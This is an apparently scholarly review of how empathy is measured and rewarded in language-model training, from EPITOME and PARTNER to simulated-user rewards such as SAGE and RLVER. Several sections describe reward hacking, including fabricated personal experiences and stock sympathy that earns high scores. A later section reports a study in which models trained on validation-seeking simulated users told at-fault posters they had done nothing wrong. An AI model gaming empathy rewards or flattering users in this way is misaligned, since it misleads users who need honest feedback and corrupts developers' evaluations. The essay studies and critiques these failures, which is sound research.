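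Definitions of empathy in language technology are often even looser. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022), Lahnala, Welch and colleagues sorted papers into six groups by their definitions, ranging from papers that give none and sometimes associate empathy with politeness or courtesy to papers with thorough definitions drawn from theory. They attribute low construct validity to missing and abstract definitions, and criticise the field for concentrating on emotional empathy and neglecting cognitive empathy. In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (2024), Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues surveyed 21 dialogue systems and found that studies tended to rely on a single empathy score that others could not reproduce.

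### Four things the markers might indicate

The four things empathy might consist of each need different evidence. Only the replier can report what the replier feels. To check whether the replier understood the recipient, a researcher needs facts about the recipient's situation to compare with the reply. Finding out whether the recipient felt understood requires the recipient's own report. Testing whether the reply improved the recipient's welfare requires a later measurement and a comparison group who received something else.

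Suppose a bored clerk who has worked in care homes for years tells the woman who missed the care home's call: "You've answered for two years, so one missed call isn't neglect. Homes ring again if it's urgent. Ask the night desk, then sleep." The clerk feels nothing for her, but he understands her situation exactly, and his advice may be the best she gets that night. She might feel understood or brushed off.

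Suppose a volunteer skims her post and pastes in a sentence written last year for another carer: "You have carried this for so long that putting it down for one evening feels like a betrayal." The woman weeps with relief because she believes somebody finally sees what her life is like, but the sentence only happens to fit. A rater who read only this exchange would probably credit the volunteer with deep understanding. A rater who saw the same sentence under fifty other posts would realize that it was reused. Scoring each reply alone therefore can't distinguish understanding from a well-chosen template, but comparing replies across messages can.

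How understood the recipient feels also depends on things outside the text, such as who they believe wrote it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI than when they believed a comparable message came from a person. A score computed from the words would be the same in both cases. If a developer validated the score on messages that recipients believed a person had written, it could overstate how heard people feel when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

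### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Markers would be easier to treat as signs of feeling if people who felt more empathy expressed more of it. Kumar's group, which also compared expert and LLM raters, tested this on a platform called Lend an Ear. Each of 968 Americans had three short text conversations with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose relative had cancer. An LLM judge raised participants' scores for encouraging the partner to say more, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding, and lowered them for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing emotions.

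Two self-report questionnaires on general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variance in these scores, and participants' reports of how much they had empathised in a particular conversation explained 0.1%. Participants said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding after 87% of conversations, but the judge found that they had shown it effectively in only 9%.

Random error can't account for correlations this low. Shared variance of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Even if the questionnaire and the judge each had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for attenuation would raise that only to 0.13. But the setting may have weakened the link. Participants were role-playing with a program, and some may have felt little for it, whatever they reported. The judge also counted only recommended behaviours, so a participant who showed feeling by describing their own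 loss could have lost points.

Coaching raised participants' scores without trying to change what they felt. After a conversation, some participants received about 120 words of feedback from an LLM coach and could ask it questions. Their scores rose by 2.9 points, or 0.98 standard deviations. Scores before coaching ranged from −11 to 12. Two videos lasting 92 seconds in total raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations. Because the coach's feedback covered the same six behaviours that the judge scored, Kumar and colleagues also asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations. These raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five and 93% when they differed by ten. According to the paper, the average gain from coaching would lead an observer to prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time,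 but the paper's regression implies about 58% for a gap of 2.9 points.

The experiment is strong evidence that such scores don't measure feeling, even when people write the text. It also shows that people can learn the markers quickly. It can't show whether the coached participants made anyone feel more understood, because the recipients were language models.

When Kumar and colleagues had four language models play the supporter, the models scored highly but repeated themselves. The researchers measured a message's novelty as its distance from the most similar message in another conversation of the same kind, where zero means identical content. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, against 0.44 for randomly chosen human conversations. Some of this gap is expected, because each model's messages came from a single source repeating a task, while the human conversations came from many writers. But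 the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations also had lower novelty, at 0.35 to 0.38.

### What EPITOME counts as empathy

In EPITOME, Sharma and colleagues measure only expressed empathy, which avoids claims about feeling. They score each of three "communication mechanisms" 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. Their example replies all respond to a person who has written "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

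| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences the post does not mention | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

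Clinical psychologists helped adapt these mechanisms from scales for face-to-face therapy and everyday interaction. The labelled exchanges come from TalkLife and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. The three scores add up to a total from 0 to 6, and the average total on TalkLife was only 1.09.

The total does not weight the mechanisms equally in practice. For interpretations, the raters labelled 2,672 replies strong and only 293 weak, so the score mostly depends on whether a reply contains an interpretation at all. For emotional reactions, they labelled 609 replies strong and 3,844 weak. A reply with any interpretation therefore received an average of 1.9 points for it, while a reply with any emotional reaction received 1.1.

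A supporter can write "I feel really sad for you" without being sad, so a high score for emotional reactions doesn't show that the supporter felt anything. Interpretations come closest to measuring understanding, but an interpretation counts as strong if it names a specific feeling or experience, and "This must be terrifying" would suit most posts about anxiety. The levels distinguish vague inferences from specific ones, but not correct inferences from plausible guesses. The pasted sentence about betrayal would probably count as a strong interpretation. Most of the clerk's message is advice and information, which score nothing, so the template could easily score higher.

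A reply can also be rated a strong interpretation if the supporter describes a similar experience of their own, such as "I also have anxiety attacks at times". If true, this can be good evidence that a person understands. But a language model rewarded on this scale could earn points by making up such an experience. Under the six behaviours in Lend an Ear, turning to one's own experience counts as a fault, so the same sentence might raise one empathy score and lower another.

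Sharma and colleagues claimed that EPITOME gives a comprehensive picture of expressed empathy and that its components matter in supportive conversations. They cited psychotherapy research for the link between expressed empathy and good outcomes, but their own evidence came from how people on TalkLife reacted. Besides the increase in follows, replies with strong expressions of empathy received 45% more likes than replies with none. Strong explorations were the exception, with 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. Likes and follows suggest that recipients appreciated a reply, and perhaps felt understood, but they don't show whether anyone was better off.

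In a small demonstration, three people rewrote replies with feedback based on EPITOME and the classifier, and their average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One of them turned a suggestion to try meditation into a message saying they had struggled with the same thing and that "it really pains me" to hear of it. The new message is kinder, but it is unknown whether the writer had ever struggled with the same thing or felt any pain on reading the post.

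### Scoring a reply without reading the message

A measure of understanding has to compare a reply with the message it answers. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, tested whether existing systems did this. They built a simple model that checks whether a reply resembles a small set of empathetic examples and never sees the original message. It did about as well as earlier systems on standard benchmarks, and it beat the best of them by 16.7 points at picking out the phrases that make a reply empathetic.

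Lee and colleagues then kept the replies the same but changed the messages they answered, which changed what the replies meant. Existing systems still labelled the replies as empathetic. In an invented example, the reply "This must be terrifying" answers someone who has just announced a promotion.

Sharma and colleagues' results for their own classifier are consistent with this. When they removed the seeker's post from its input, accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the mechanism and the website. A stricter measure, which weights rare and common levels equally, fell by up to 8 points, so the classifier made some use of the post.

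A classifier that scores a reply without considering the original post does little harm in a study of human conversations, because volunteers rarely write "This must be terrifying" in reply to cheerful news. But a language model trained with the classifier's scores as rewards could get the same score by using the phrase in reply to any post.

### What three rewards pay for

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) was one of the early papers to use EPITOME as a reward. Its system, PARTNER, was meant to help human supporters, and learned to insert or replace sentences in their drafts to express more empathy. PARTNER's language model was adapted from GPT-2, which is very small by later standards.

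The reward had terms for empathy, fluency, specificity to the seeker's post, and diversity across replies. The EPITOME classifier supplied the empathy term. The fluency term was included because a policy might otherwise produce something like "Scary it is manic being". Sharma and colleagues designed the specificity and diversity terms to prevent a policy from turning every draft into "I understand how you feel". The diversity term is particularly relevant to the pasted template, which a rater can't recognise from one exchange.

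A specific reply can be inaccurate. In the paper's main example, a seeker writes, "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." The draft reply tells the seeker not to worry and to try to relax. The rewritten reply begins, "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!" and adds that the writer is sorry. But the seeker hasn't said which part of the disorder is causing trouble. If it is depression, the rewritten reply is more specific than the draft but wrong, and it would probably still count as a strong interpretation.

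*Empathy-R1* trains a model to answer long posts on Chinese counselling sites. Before it answers, the model writes an analysis in four labelled parts: the user's emotions and their context, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the user wants, and a strategy for the reply. The reward gives one point for format and one for the answer. A program awards the format point if it finds the required tags around the four parts and the answer. It does not assess the text between the tags, so an analysis that misreads the user earns the same format point as a perceptive one.

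For the answer point, a second model converts the question and the answer into vectors and measures the angle between them. The researchers trained it to place counsellors' answers closer to the question than three kinds of poor answer: replies with the wrong emotion, generic sentences and answers to other questions. The training loss for a question $q$, a good answer $a^+$ and a poor one $a^-$ is

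$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(q,a^-) - \cos(q,a^+) + m\big)$$

where the cosine is higher for closer vectors and $m$ is the margin by which the good answer should win. Since the poor answers include generic sentences, stock sympathy ought to do badly. That is a real advantage over a classifier that mostly ignores the question. What the score captures, though, is how well an answer suits a question, and a policy might also raise it by repeating the user's words, as some of the chatbots that Deriu's team trained on dialogue scores learned to do.

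The threshold on this score also limits what the policy can learn. The policy writes four answers to each question. Suppose it has learned the format and 90% of its answers pass. All four will then pass for about 66% of questions ($0.9^4$) and receive identical rewards, so training on those questions doesn't favor a perceptive answer over an adequate one.

*PERM* is the only one of the three that scores the model's written analysis of the user. Its resonation and expression scores cover the supporter's side of the exchange, its reception score covers the seeker's, and its penalty for poor general quality represents a bystander's view. The reception score is a guess about a single reply, whereas a system called RLVER simulates a user's feelings over a whole conversation.

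Scoring the analysis appears to matter. When Wang and colleagues removed the score for resonation, the trained model's total on EQ-Bench3 fell from 66.6 to 62.3 out of 100, the same total as a model trained on a general-purpose reward. Removing the score for expression lowered the total by only 0.4 points, and removing the score for reception lowered it by 1.0. This is the best sign from the three projects that rewarding attempts at understanding can achieve something that rewarding style does not, although an LLM also judged the benchmark.

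However, the judge can't check the analysis against a real person. Wang and colleagues took short dialogues from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o write a fuller scenario and a persona for each. One of their showcase users is Emily, a 32-year-old mother who writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. They infer that she is exhausted underneath because the scenario calls this a rare quiet moment, and they praise the trained model for describing it as "a little bittersweet". Under their criteria, an analysis scores lower if it misses hidden feelings like this. A real Emily might simply have been enjoying the quiet. A response that took her at her word would then be accurate, but it would probably score lower. The judge rewards depth of inference, which is a sign of understanding only when the inference is right.

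### The human evidence behind the rewards

| Reward | What its main terms come closest to measuring | Who judged the replies |
|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | Statements of feeling and understanding | Experts in clinical psychology |
| *Empathy-R1* | Fit between answer and question, a part of understanding | 20 members of the public |
| *PERM* | Depth of understanding, and a guess at how understood the user feels | 68 online participants |

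Sharma and colleagues reported that PARTNER's improvement in empathy was more than 35% larger than that of rival methods. But the EPITOME classifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so exploiting a flaw in the classifier would also have raised the measured empathy. Experts in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of the rival methods for empathy, specificity and fluency, which is better evidence. They were judging text on behalf of someone else, but they could at least notice an empty phrase that the classifier had overrated.

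A later result is less encouraging. As a comparison for *PERM*, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward modelled on PARTNER's. On EQ-Bench3, its warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, while depth of insight barely changed (12.0 to 12.1) and demonstrated empathy fell from 12.6 to 12.4. The model seems to have gained little beyond markers of empathy. But the differences are small, and the description of this comparison mentions only classifiers, so the reward may have left out PARTNER's terms for specificity and diversity. If it did, the result is better evidence about the EPITOME classifier than about PARTNER as designed.

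The annotators for *Empathy-R1* ranked six models' answers to a sample of 100 questions. They placed the trained model first 44.3% of the time and the runner-up 16.3%, a ratio of 2.7, though the paper's conclusion gives it as nearly four. The lead was narrower on questions from an older dataset, at 37.5% to 28.0%. Each ranking was an overall judgement of fluency, recognition of the user's problem, comfort and practical advice, so a model could be ranked first for its advice alone.

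These rankings don't show whether the four-part analysis helped. To test that, the researchers trained a version without it and compared the two on how much their wording overlapped with counsellors' answers and how varied their vocabulary was. With the analysis, one measure of overlap rose from 0.296 to 0.314, which they took as a sign of better answers. Another, based on longer matching sequences of words, fell from 0.054 to 0.045, which they attributed to more sophisticated rephrasing. If higher and lower overlap are both interpreted as support for the method, these measures can hardly provide evidence against it.

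The *PERM* study asked participants, in a single question, which response better grasped the user's emotions and made more effort to take care of the user. A participant who thought one response understood the user better and the other was kinder would have had to choose between them, and the data would not show the reason for the choice. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' July 2026 version gives a preference of 70%, but only the harder scenarios from EQ-Bench3 produced figures close to that. On everyday dialogues, *PERM* tied with the general-purpose reward, with a margin of error of 10.3 points either way, so it could be moderately better or worse there.

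None of the three projects asked the people who had written the messages whether they felt understood, and none followed anyone over time.

### Eighteen tasks called empathy

If all these scores measured the same quality, validating one would give a developer some confidence in the rest. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, with 18 prediction tasks from nine English datasets that researchers use to study empathy. In one task, a model predicts how much concern people reported after reading a news story. In others, it predicts EPITOME levels, counsellors' behaviours, or the emotion in a conversation.

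If two tasks depend on the same quality, training on one should help with the other. Lahnala and colleagues tested for this transfer by first training a small add-on to a language model for each task. They then trained the model on a second task with the first add-on in place and compared the result with training on the second task alone. Pairing each of the 18 tasks with the other 17 gave 306 trials.

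Statistically significant gains were rare, and significant losses were much more common. At the usual 5% threshold, about fifteen of 306 trials would reach significance by chance, so a handful of gains would be weak evidence of improvement.

Two of the researchers had also rated how detailed each task's definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. Differences in these ratings predicted the effect of transfer better than any other factor the researchers examined, including the number of examples and the similarity of the texts. The researchers classed EPITOME's three scales as abstract because annotators assign a general level instead of labelling a particular behaviour. Training on another task first never significantly improved performance on an abstract task.

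The results count against treating the 18 tasks as measures of one construct, but not decisively. The datasets range from tweets to essays, and a model might fail to transfer what it learned because the texts differ. The study also didn't compare these tasks with unrelated ones. If training on spam detection lowered performance just as much, the drop would be little evidence about empathy.

Transfer would also fail between two good measures of different things. The news task measures what readers felt, while EPITOME measures what supporters wrote, and in Lend an Ear felt and expressed empathy were almost unrelated. Failed transfer doesn't make either measure invalid for its own purpose, but it does mean that a developer can't defend an empathy reward with evidence for another scale of the same name.

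### Form and function

*HEART* (2026) directly compares people and language models on 300 emotional-support conversations, each of which stops just before the supporter's next message. Twelve people together wrote three replies to each conversation, and 16 language models also wrote replies. Human raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. When one reply was a person's and the other a model's, raters chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The paper nevertheless concludes that models reproduce the form of empathic behaviour more faithfully than its function, by which it means adaptive reasoning and judgement about the situation.

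The preferences support the claim about form. The claim about function depends first on a count of support strategies, for which an LLM sorted the replies into 15 types, such as reassurance, clarification and reframing. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. The paper interprets the smaller gap as a sign that people adapt to each situation.

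But the human figure combines twelve writers. If one always reassured people and another always asked questions, their combined replies would look balanced even though neither writer adapted to the situation. The instructions also differed. The models' prompt told them to acknowledge feelings, which may be why they relied so heavily on acknowledgement. A fairer test would check whether a single writer, human or model, changes strategy when the situation changes.

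The other support comes from 20 conversations that an LLM had rewritten to make the person seeking help hostile. *HEART* reports that human responders more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models kept reassuring the person. Such a difference would matter, but the paper reports both that ratings on these conversations were similar to those on the others and that the leading models lost their advantage over the average human. With only 20 conversations, it is hard to tell whether the models lost any of that advantage.

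One of the paper's measures suggests the opposite. Attunement, the degree to which a reply follows the details of the conversation, is its closest equivalent to accurate understanding. The LLM judges gave GPT-5 an attunement score of 91.3 and the best human replies 51.2. Those judges may well be wrong, and the paper argues that LLMs reward the language of empathy more readily than real insight. But the human raters gave only overall preferences, so there are no human attunement scores to compare with the judges' scores. Hippocratic AI, the company behind the study, has a commercial interest in the ranking, in which its own model came second.

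If function means a reply's effect on the person who receives it, *HEART* did not measure the function of replies written by either models or people. The conversations came from an existing dataset, and the people seeking help in them never saw the new replies. The paper acknowledges that it assesses how empathic a reply sounds to evaluators, which may differ from how supported someone feels.

In *HEART*, LLM judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%), but on only 61.3% of the ambiguous ones. When they disagreed, the judges tended to prefer warm replies that ignored the particulars of the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." A judge used as a reward in training would face many ambiguous comparisons, and a small preference for stock sympathy could decide a large share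 of them.

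## Empathy scored by a simulated recipient's feelings

For *HEART*, people and models judged replies meant for somebody else. *Echo-N1* argues that outside annotators can never fully take a user's perspective, so their ratings of empathy drift towards their own preferences. Developers cannot ask real recipients in distress to rate the many thousands of replies that a model writes in training, so some have a language model play the recipient and use its simulated feelings as the reward. Of the four things that empathy might consist of, this reward is meant to measure how a reply affects the recipient as they read it.

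### A user with a hidden wish

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, describe SAGE, a system that simulates the recipient. An LLM first writes a persona with a job, hobbies and a way of speaking, based on a few character traits, an age and three lines the person might say to friends. It then adds the background to a particular problem, a goal for the conversation and one of eight hidden intentions, which the user may not reveal. For example, the user may want advice, help in reflecting on what they did, praise, or reassurance that they were not at fault. The background also specifies which kinds of reply will improve or worsen the user's mood.

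A profile for the woman who missed the care home's call might describe her as a 52-year-old school secretary whose brother never helps. Her hidden intention could be to hear that she did nothing wrong, or to get help thinking honestly about why she let the phone ring. Her first message might be the same in either case.

Each user has an emotion score from 0 to 100. After every reply, the simulator answers questions about what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, what the user is thinking and how the user feels about it. The simulator then picks a number from −10 to 10, adds it to the score and writes the user's next message in the new mood. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user breaks off the conversation. The prompt defines emotion as how much the user enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. This is not quite the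 same as feeling understood, and it has little to do with how the user fares afterwards.

In one of the paper's examples, a lonely collector with a score of 40 says something is missing from the events they go to. GPT-4o suggested they might be looking for a deeper connection, and the score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score fell to 30. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" with exercises for closing them, and the score rose by five points.

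Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. The policy talks to a simulated user for at most ten turns, and the final score becomes the reward for the whole conversation:

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \quad -10 \le \Delta_t \le 10, \qquad r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Here $e_t$ is the emotion score after turn $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the change the simulator chose, and $T$ is the last turn. If the woman starts at 40 and four replies change her score by 8, −3, 6 and 9, she ends at 60. The reward is 0.6, and it also applies to the reply that lowered her score.

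The "V" in RLVER stands for "verifiable", which usually describes rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against a known result. In RLVER, a reader can follow the reasoning behind the simulator's score, but there is no real user whose feelings could confirm or contradict the score.

### What RLVER gained

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios and tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, which consists of 100 other scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. They compared Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). They also compared models that wrote out their reasoning before each reply with models that replied immediately.

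| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning step | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning step | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning step | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning step | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The best model rose from 13.3 to 79.2, almost level with GPT-4o. The share of its conversations that ended with a fully satisfied user rose from 2% to 42%. On everyday chit-chat with simulated users, which it had not trained on, it gained much less and finished 19 points behind GPT-4o. Some of what it learned was probably specific to the kind of scenario used in training.

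According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, the models without a reasoning step tended to give safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". These models still averaged above 60, so stock reassurance, which includes the phrase that the EPITOME classifier overrated, seems to have kept many simulated users fairly happy. Calling the replies generic may be too harsh, though, because in an LLM judge's ratings, PPO without reasoning improved personalised, practical suggestions more than PPO with reasoning did.

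Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their default simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal. They also built a stricter version, which reveals less and requires its goal to be met. In a test with fixed replies, the default user's mood improved after 52.4% of them and the strict user's after 33.1%. But training with strict users produced worse models. PPO with a reasoning step scored 66.4 on the benchmark, compared with 79.2 when trained with default users, and without the reasoning step it scored only 19.8. Models trained with default users scored higher even when tested with strict ones, probably because strict users give a weak model too little encouragement for it to learn what works.

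A simulator can also give partial credit. The prompt in *EIBench* (2026) allows a generic acknowledgement to change the user's anger or trust by one or two points, and a reply that addresses the actual concern to change it by three to five. Larger improvements normally take several consistent turns. Stock sympathy would still earn a small reward under such a scale.

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their models did not hack the reward, because higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. This rules out only one sign of reward hacking. During training, praise and attempts to name the user's deeper feelings became much more common, while advice stayed rare. The team interprets this change as a move towards genuine empathy. However, 57 of the 500 training users wanted praise and 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault, so flattery would have raised scores with about a quarter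 of them whether or not the model had understood their situation.

### Whether a real recipient would feel the same

The most prominent evidence for SAGE's validity is a correlation of 0.82 between its emotion scores and scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. People ordinarily fill in this questionnaire to describe how well someone they have a relationship with, such as a counsellor, understands and respects them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead. While playing the user, the model had produced both an emotion score and a record of the user's thoughts. It then read those thoughts and rated how well they fitted 12 statements from a short form of the inventory.

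The correlation therefore compares a simulated user's score with an LLM's rating of that user's simulated thoughts, and the same model produced both the score and the thoughts. Suppose the simulated woman reads "You are not alone", thinks "At last, somebody understands" and gains eight points. The judge will rate her as feeling understood, and the two measures will agree, even if most real people in her position would have closed the app. The correlation of 0.82 does show that the simulator's scores are consistent with the thoughts it writes, which is worth checking because an LLM could attach almost any number to a paragraph of feelings. But this is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because the two measures share nearly all of their method.

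A second correlation, of 0.79, is slightly more independent because DeepSeek-V3 read the conversation instead of the thoughts, and rated how natural, attentive and emotionally connected it was. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tried other models as the simulated user. The rankings of ten supporters stayed similar, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94, but the average score rose from 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 to between 58.3 and 64.8 with the others. GPT-4o scored most generously and rewarded phrases such as "Everything will be fine!", which DeepSeek-V3 marked down. The score for stock sympathy therefore depends partly on which model plays the user. *EMPA* (2026) uses one model to play the user and another to judge progress. Separating the roles in this way would remove some of the shared method, but a real recipient would still be needed.

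Elsewhere in the paper, four human annotators judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall at 100 moments from conversations, using the same information the simulator had. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. When shown the simulator's reasoning, they called it reasonable in 89.5% of cases.

This is better evidence than either correlation, but it doesn't establish whether SAGE predicts feelings. The annotators, none of whom was the person with the problem, could read the hidden intention and the rules about what would please the user, so their agreement mainly shows that the simulator plays a character as written. They judged the direction of a change and not its size. If moods rose in most of the moments they judged, much of the agreement could also be due to chance.

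Huang and colleagues retested RLVER with three newer LLM judges, and their results add to the doubt. RLVER scored 46.5 to 65.0 on the Sentient Benchmark, still well above the untrained model's 7.6 to 31.9. But on EQ-Bench3, which doesn't use SAGE's simulated users, it led the untrained model by at most 1.7 points out of 100, and with one judge it was slightly behind.

Their human comparison supports the same conclusion. It included MICA, another model trained in conversation with simulated users, which led RLVER by 18 to 32 points on the Sentient Benchmark. Yet when annotators picked the best of three replies, they chose RLVER's 107 times and MICA's 104 times. The test was rough, because the annotators saw single replies instead of whole conversations, and MICA may often have come second to the team's own model, which won overall. Even so, one might have expected a lead that large to show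 in the annotators' choices.

### Improving a mood and tracking it

A supporter can improve people's moods without tracking them accurately. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Can You Break RLVER?*. They ran 480 dialogues across eight conditions, using six kinds of difficult conversation in which simulated users manipulate the model, become increasingly upset, or press it for unconditional validation. The RLVER model trained with PPO and a reasoning step had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. It also detected hidden intentions 47% more often, but it was not significantly better at tracking users' emotional states (p = 0.650).

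With about 60 dialogues per condition, the study could have missed a small improvement in tracking. S K and colleagues also warn that they measured only the tracking visible in the model's output, with one family of simulators, and that this is not evidence about internal understanding. Still, the pattern fits the reward, which depends on the user's final mood and gives no separate credit for tracking it along the way. The gain in detecting intentions also fits, because a model that guesses what a user wants to hear can say it.

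### When some users want only validation

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) investigated what a policy learns when some of its users privately want validation. The policy might learn to recognise these users and endorse only them, which they call targeting. Or, if it can't tell what each user wants, it might become readier to tell everyone that they did nothing wrong. In the second case, the woman who wants to think honestly about the missed call would get the reply meant for the woman who wants to be cleared of blame.

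The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in RLVER's environment, with Qwen3.6 as the simulator, and varied only the mix of users. Validation-seekers made up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of users. RLVER's own mix has 24.6%, which combines users who want praise and users who want to hear that they were not at fault. They did three training runs for each mix except the 12% mix, which had one.

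The trained models then answered 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy, and Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labeled a reply as endorsing the poster if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

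Unlike SAGE's correlations, these labels have a fairly direct human check. Two annotators who did not know the hypothesis labelled 150 replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.82. Where they agreed, the judges matched them on at least 96% of replies. Of 52 warm replies that named a fault, the judges counted only 7 as endorsement, which is discriminant evidence that the label measures something other than warmth.

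The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, endorsement of these posters rose by 3.1 percentage points according to Qwen3.6 and by 4.4 according to Gemma-4. The three Qwen models trained without validation-seekers endorsed between 34% and 36%. The result therefore depended on which simulated recipients were in the pool, and training on simulated feelings did not in itself make the model more indulgent. Individual runs varied widely, and endorsement changed less in one run with 50% validation-seekers than in one with 24.6%.

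Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Some posts ended with a request such as "Please be honest with me: if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly." Across the six runs with the two larger shares, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with a request and 12.7 without one. A request blocked an estimated 13% of the increase (interval −18% to 34%), so modest protection remains possible. Requests also had little effect on the untrained model.

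A policy that can't tell its users apart will do whatever scores best on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsement adds 30 points to the final score of a user who wants it and subtracts 10 from anyone else's. If 24.6% of users want it, the average change is 0.246 × 30 − 0.754 × 10, or about −0.2 points. At 50%, the average change is a gain of 10 points. If other users mind endorsement less in some conversations, it raises the average score there at a lower share, which would explain why the model changed gradually.

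The training conversations fit this account. Predicting what a user wanted from their first message gave a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users who wanted reflection or analysis, the endorsement rate rose from 71% to 92%.

### Criterion and discrimination

A model that endorses more at-fault posters may have become worse at telling who is at fault. Or it may tell them apart as well as before and need less persuading to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect a signal from how ready they are to report one, distinguishes these possibilities. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters. Then

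$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, $d'$, is zero when the model endorses both groups equally often and grows as it separates them. The criterion, $c$, falls when the model endorses everybody more readily.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a discrimination of $d' = 0.69$ and a criterion of $c = 0.07$. With Qwen3.6's labels, the criterion fell by 0.46 and discrimination rose by 0.12 as the share of validation-seekers rose by 50 percentage points. Those changes would take the untrained model to endorsing about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of those at fault. With Gemma-4's labels, the criterion fell further, by 0.69, and discrimination again did not fall.

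So the training did not damage the model's ability to treat the two groups differently. This counts against the simple explanation that rewarding good moods destroys understanding. It also suggests that developers should make the model less ready to endorse, perhaps by adding simulated users who reward being challenged, rather than teach it to recognise fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues had not found a reliable remedy, since the penalties on endorsement they tried worked in only some runs.

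An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. If endorsing a blameless poster and declining to endorse an at-fault one both count as correct, accuracy on the same figures would rise from about 64% to about 65%, even though the model told half of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong.

Two checks support the user mix as the cause. Distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, did not explain the increase. The increase also did not depend on using the emotion score as the reward. When the researchers replaced that score with an LLM judge's rating of the whole conversation, the difference between the 50% and 0% mixes, for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, shrank only from 17.4 points to 13.1. The judge received neither the user's goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. However, its input still included the users' reactions,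 and contented users probably raised its ratings.

When the policy had access to each user's goal during training, it learned to tailor its endorsements to that goal. It endorsed nearly everyone whose stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did.

Whether a simulated recipient's feelings are a valid measure of empathy depends on what empathy means. A user who wants to hear that she is blameless may well feel better when a model tells her so, and a high score would accurately reflect that effect. If empathy means understanding her situation or improving her welfare, the same score can be misleading, because the reply may do neither.

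### Benchmarks and released models

Existing benchmarks did not detect the shift. ELEPHANT's own validation metric changed by −8.4 to +1.8 points, because it also counts most warm replies that name a fault as validating. On SycophancyEval, which tests for sycophancy in other ways, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the untrained one. On EQ-Bench3 they scored between 48 and 58, compared with 50.3 before training, and their ranking did not match the share of validation-seekers. The same models endorsed 6 to 25 percentage points more of the at-fault posters than before training.

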